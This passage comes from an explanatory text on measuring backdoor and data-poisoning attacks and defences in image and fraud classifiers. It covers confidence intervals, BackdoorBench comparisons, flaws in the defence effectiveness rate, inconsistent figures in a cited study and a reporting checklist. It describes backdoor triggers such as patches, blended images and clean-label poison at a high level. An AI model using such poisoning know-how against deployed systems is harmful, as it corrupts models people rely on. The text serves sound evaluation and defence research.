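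The simple formula fails for small experiments with extreme results. If all ten trials succeed, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and its 95% version uses *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Ten successes in ten trials give a range from 72% to 100%, and seven in ten give 40% to 89%.

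Smaller differences take a lot of computing to confirm. An experimenter needs about 200 trials of each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. At the speed Xu and colleagues reported for training from scratch on CIFAR-10, those trials would take one graphics card about two weeks per attack. Testing both attacks on the same targets can reduce the number of trials needed, because easy and hard targets then affect both equally.

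The trials must also be independent. If a backdoor works on 90% of 9,000 test images, the formula gives a standard error of only 0.3 points, but that error applies to a single trained model. The success rate on another model trained on new poison might differ by far more. For a claim about the attack in general, the sample size is the number of times the experimenter made new poison and trained a victim model on it.

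A difference between two attacks' results may come from the set-up even when it is clearly larger than chance, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found when they changed the training settings of published attacks. The best way to rule this out is to run both attacks under the same conditions.

### What shared code can settle

BackdoorBench is a public collection of code for comparing and reproducing results. It contains 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences, and users can also download the poisoned data and trained models. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet, with four network designs and five poisoning budgets from 0.1% to 10%.

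They report 11,492 pairs of an attack and a defence. Testing every combination would have produced 15,360, so about a quarter are missing. If the missing runs are mostly difficult, a method's average may look too good. A fair comparison of two defences should use only the combinations for which both have results.

In the main comparison, most defences removed BadNets, a backdoor that uses a small patch as its trigger. Blended, an old attack that lays a faint picture over the whole image, still succeeded against many of them. Most defences did noticeably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

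Wu and colleagues summarise each defence in a score called the defence effectiveness rate. With *S* for the attack success rate and *A* for clean accuracy, it is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\, S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}) - \max(0,\, A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935. But a defence that ruins the model can also score above 0.5. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model starts from the same figures, the attacker's target is "airplane", and after the defence the model classifies every image as "frog". Attack success falls to zero and clean accuracy to 10%, which gives a score of 0.56.

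The score would be even less suitable for the credit card data. Suppose a trigger makes the detector flag legitimate payments as fraud 95% of the time, and a defence turns the detector into a model that never reports fraud. Attack success falls to zero and accuracy falls by at most 0.17 percentage points, so the model scores about 0.97 even though it detects no fraud.

A larger poisoning budget can make a backdoor easier to remove. Against several defences that fine-tune the model on clean data, attack success first rose with the budget and then fell sharply. Another defence, ABL, uses the loss early in training to pick out 500 suspicious images. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the images it picked were poisoned at a budget of 5%, but all were at 10%.

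Wu and colleagues say this happens because more poison makes the difference between clean and poisoned images easier to see. A simpler reason for the clean-label attack may be that the model never trains on a clean image of the target class. A clean-label attacker can poison only the images of that class, and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set is all 5,000 of them. The model's accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning was 92% at the 10% budget, compared with 99% at the 5% budget, which is roughly the drop one would expect if it had failed to learn most of one class.

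Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, used the BackdoorBench code to study 16 methods that remove a backdoor from a trained model. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three budgets into 288 attack scenarios. In each scenario, they gave most methods 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated the test with ten random selections of these images, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

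The baselines were two methods from 2018: fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning. Among the newer fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning at stopping the attack and restoring the correct answers, and both lost more accuracy on clean images. Most methods' results also varied a lot with the attack, the dataset and the number of clean images. Progress since 2018 therefore looks smaller than most of the original papers suggest.

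The number of experiments makes these results look more precise than they are. The ten repetitions vary the clean images that the defender receives, so they can't average out a lucky choice of poison and don't reduce σ_P in the formula above.

Dunnett and colleagues also disagree with Wu and colleagues on one point. They found that the budget made little difference to most methods. Both teams used largely the same code, so the disagreement probably comes from what they chose to test:

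| | Wu and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 0.1% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Clean images for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 20 to 1,000 |
| The clean-label attack described above | Included | Not included |
| How they judged the effect of the budget | A separate curve for each attack | Results pooled over attacks, datasets and networks |

Pooling can hide an effect if a larger budget helps some attacks and hurts others.

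Shared code removes differences in how researchers program an attack or train a victim model, but they still have to choose the conditions and settings. Dunnett and colleagues used the toolkit's default settings where it supplied them, and they point out that a real defender has no triggered images for tuning a method. An error in shared code would also affect every paper that uses it. Wu and colleagues left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings, so their results cover only methods that are easier to reproduce and configure. Of the four datasets discussed here, both teams tested only CIFAR-10.

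### Comparing losses on different datasets

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) poisoned two datasets in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 65.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 97.2% to 74.5% on a set of a million insurance claims, some of them fraudulent. These losses of 27.2 and 22.7 points suggest that poisoning did slightly more harm to the image classifier.

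The CIFAR-10 experiment attacked a 50-layer neural network by flipping labels and swapping 500 images between categories, while the fraud experiment attacked a random forest by flipping labels only. Even with the same model and attack, the two losses would mean different things, because CIFAR-10's classes are balanced and those in the insurance data are not.

Recall gives a better idea of what happened to the fraud detector. It fell from 88% to 47%, so the detector went from missing 120 of every 1,000 frauds to missing 530.

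The insurance figures also contradict one another. If π is the share of fraud, *R* the recall and *F* the share of honest claims that the model flags, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-F) \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

After poisoning, Kure and colleagues report *R* = 47%, *F* = 2.8%, an accuracy of 74.5% and a precision of 38%. With these values, the accuracy formula gives a fraud share of 45% of claims, but the precision formula gives about 3.5%. If 3.5% is right, accuracy after poisoning should have been about 95%. The true loss would then be only a few points instead of the reported 22.7, even though the detector missed most frauds.

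Kure and colleagues say that they poisoned the cat and dog classes in CIFAR-10, whose F1 scores fell by 0.33 and 0.34. If recall fell by about as much, those two classes account for only about 7 of the 27 points lost. The other eight classes must then account for the rest, so the damage was much less specific to cats and dogs than the description of the attack suggests.

Results can change just because the records come from a different source. Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with malicious apps from Google Play, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but recall dropped from 96% to 85%. Google Play's web address had been one of the detector's strongest signs of a harmless app.

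Some comparisons between datasets are still reasonable, such as whether an effect has the same direction on each dataset, or whether methods tested under one protocol rank in the same order. The ranking often changes, as it did for intrusion detectors on NSL-KDD and newer traffic, but finding such a change is also a useful result.

Effect sizes can be compared across datasets only on a common scale. Wu and colleagues measured how often defended models classified triggered images correctly, and found that the rate fell as the number of classes grew, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But one of their unpoisoned networks classified 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and only 58% of Tiny ImageNet's, so even a perfect defence would leave many triggered Tiny ImageNet images misclassified.

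Dunnett and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the model's accuracy before the defence. If *A* is that accuracy and *R*_t the share of triggered images that the defended model classifies correctly, they calculate

$$\text{recovery difference ratio} = \frac{A - R_t}{A}$$

If a defended model classifies half of the triggered images correctly, the accuracies above give a ratio of 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on Tiny ImageNet, so 50% is a poor result on CIFAR-10 but a fairly good one on Tiny ImageNet. Measured by this ratio, most methods still did worse on datasets with more classes, which makes the trend more credible.

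For fraud, the more informative measure is the share of previously detected frauds that the poisoned model misses, which is 47% in the insurance experiment. A ratio based on accuracy would not work for fraud.

### A reporting checklist

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the reproducibility checklist that the machine learning conference NeurIPS made part of paper submission in 2019. The list below adds the items a poisoning experiment needs.

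| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Data file | Source, checksum, number of rows and records per class, and any rows or columns removed |
| Split | A list of the training, validation and test records, and whether the split is official, random or by time |
| Preparation | The order of splitting, poisoning, rescaling and rebalancing |
| Attacker | What the attacker knows about the data, model, test records and defence, and which values the attacker can change |
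| Budget | Number of poisoned records, their share of the training set and of each class, and how many remain after rebalancing |
| Poison | The finished poisoned records, or the code and seeds that produce them |
| Victim model | Design, all hyperparameters, the rule for ending training, software versions and the trained model |
| Defence | All settings, the data used to choose them, the number of trusted records and the result of an adaptive attack |
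| Repeats | Number of poison sets, number of models trained on each, and any runs that failed |
| Results | Counts as well as percentages, such as "92 of 100", with a 95% range |
| Measures | Results before and after poisoning, recall for each class and, for a backdoor, the same test without the trigger |
| Baselines | Older methods run under the same conditions with the same effort at tuning, and the score of a model that always picks the most common class |
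| Code | A command for each published table, with its expected output and running time |
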